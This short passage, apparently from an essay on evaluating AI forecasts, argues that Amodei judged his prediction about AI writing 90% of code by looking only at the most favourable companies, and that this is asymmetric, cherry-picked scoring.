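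The fifth question is whether forecasters treat hits and misses alike. Amodei counted his code forecast as a success by looking only at the companies where it came closest to being true. He would have had good reason to object if a sceptic had predicted in March 2025 that AI would not be writing 90% of the code by September, then defended that prediction by pointing only to companies that barely used AI.
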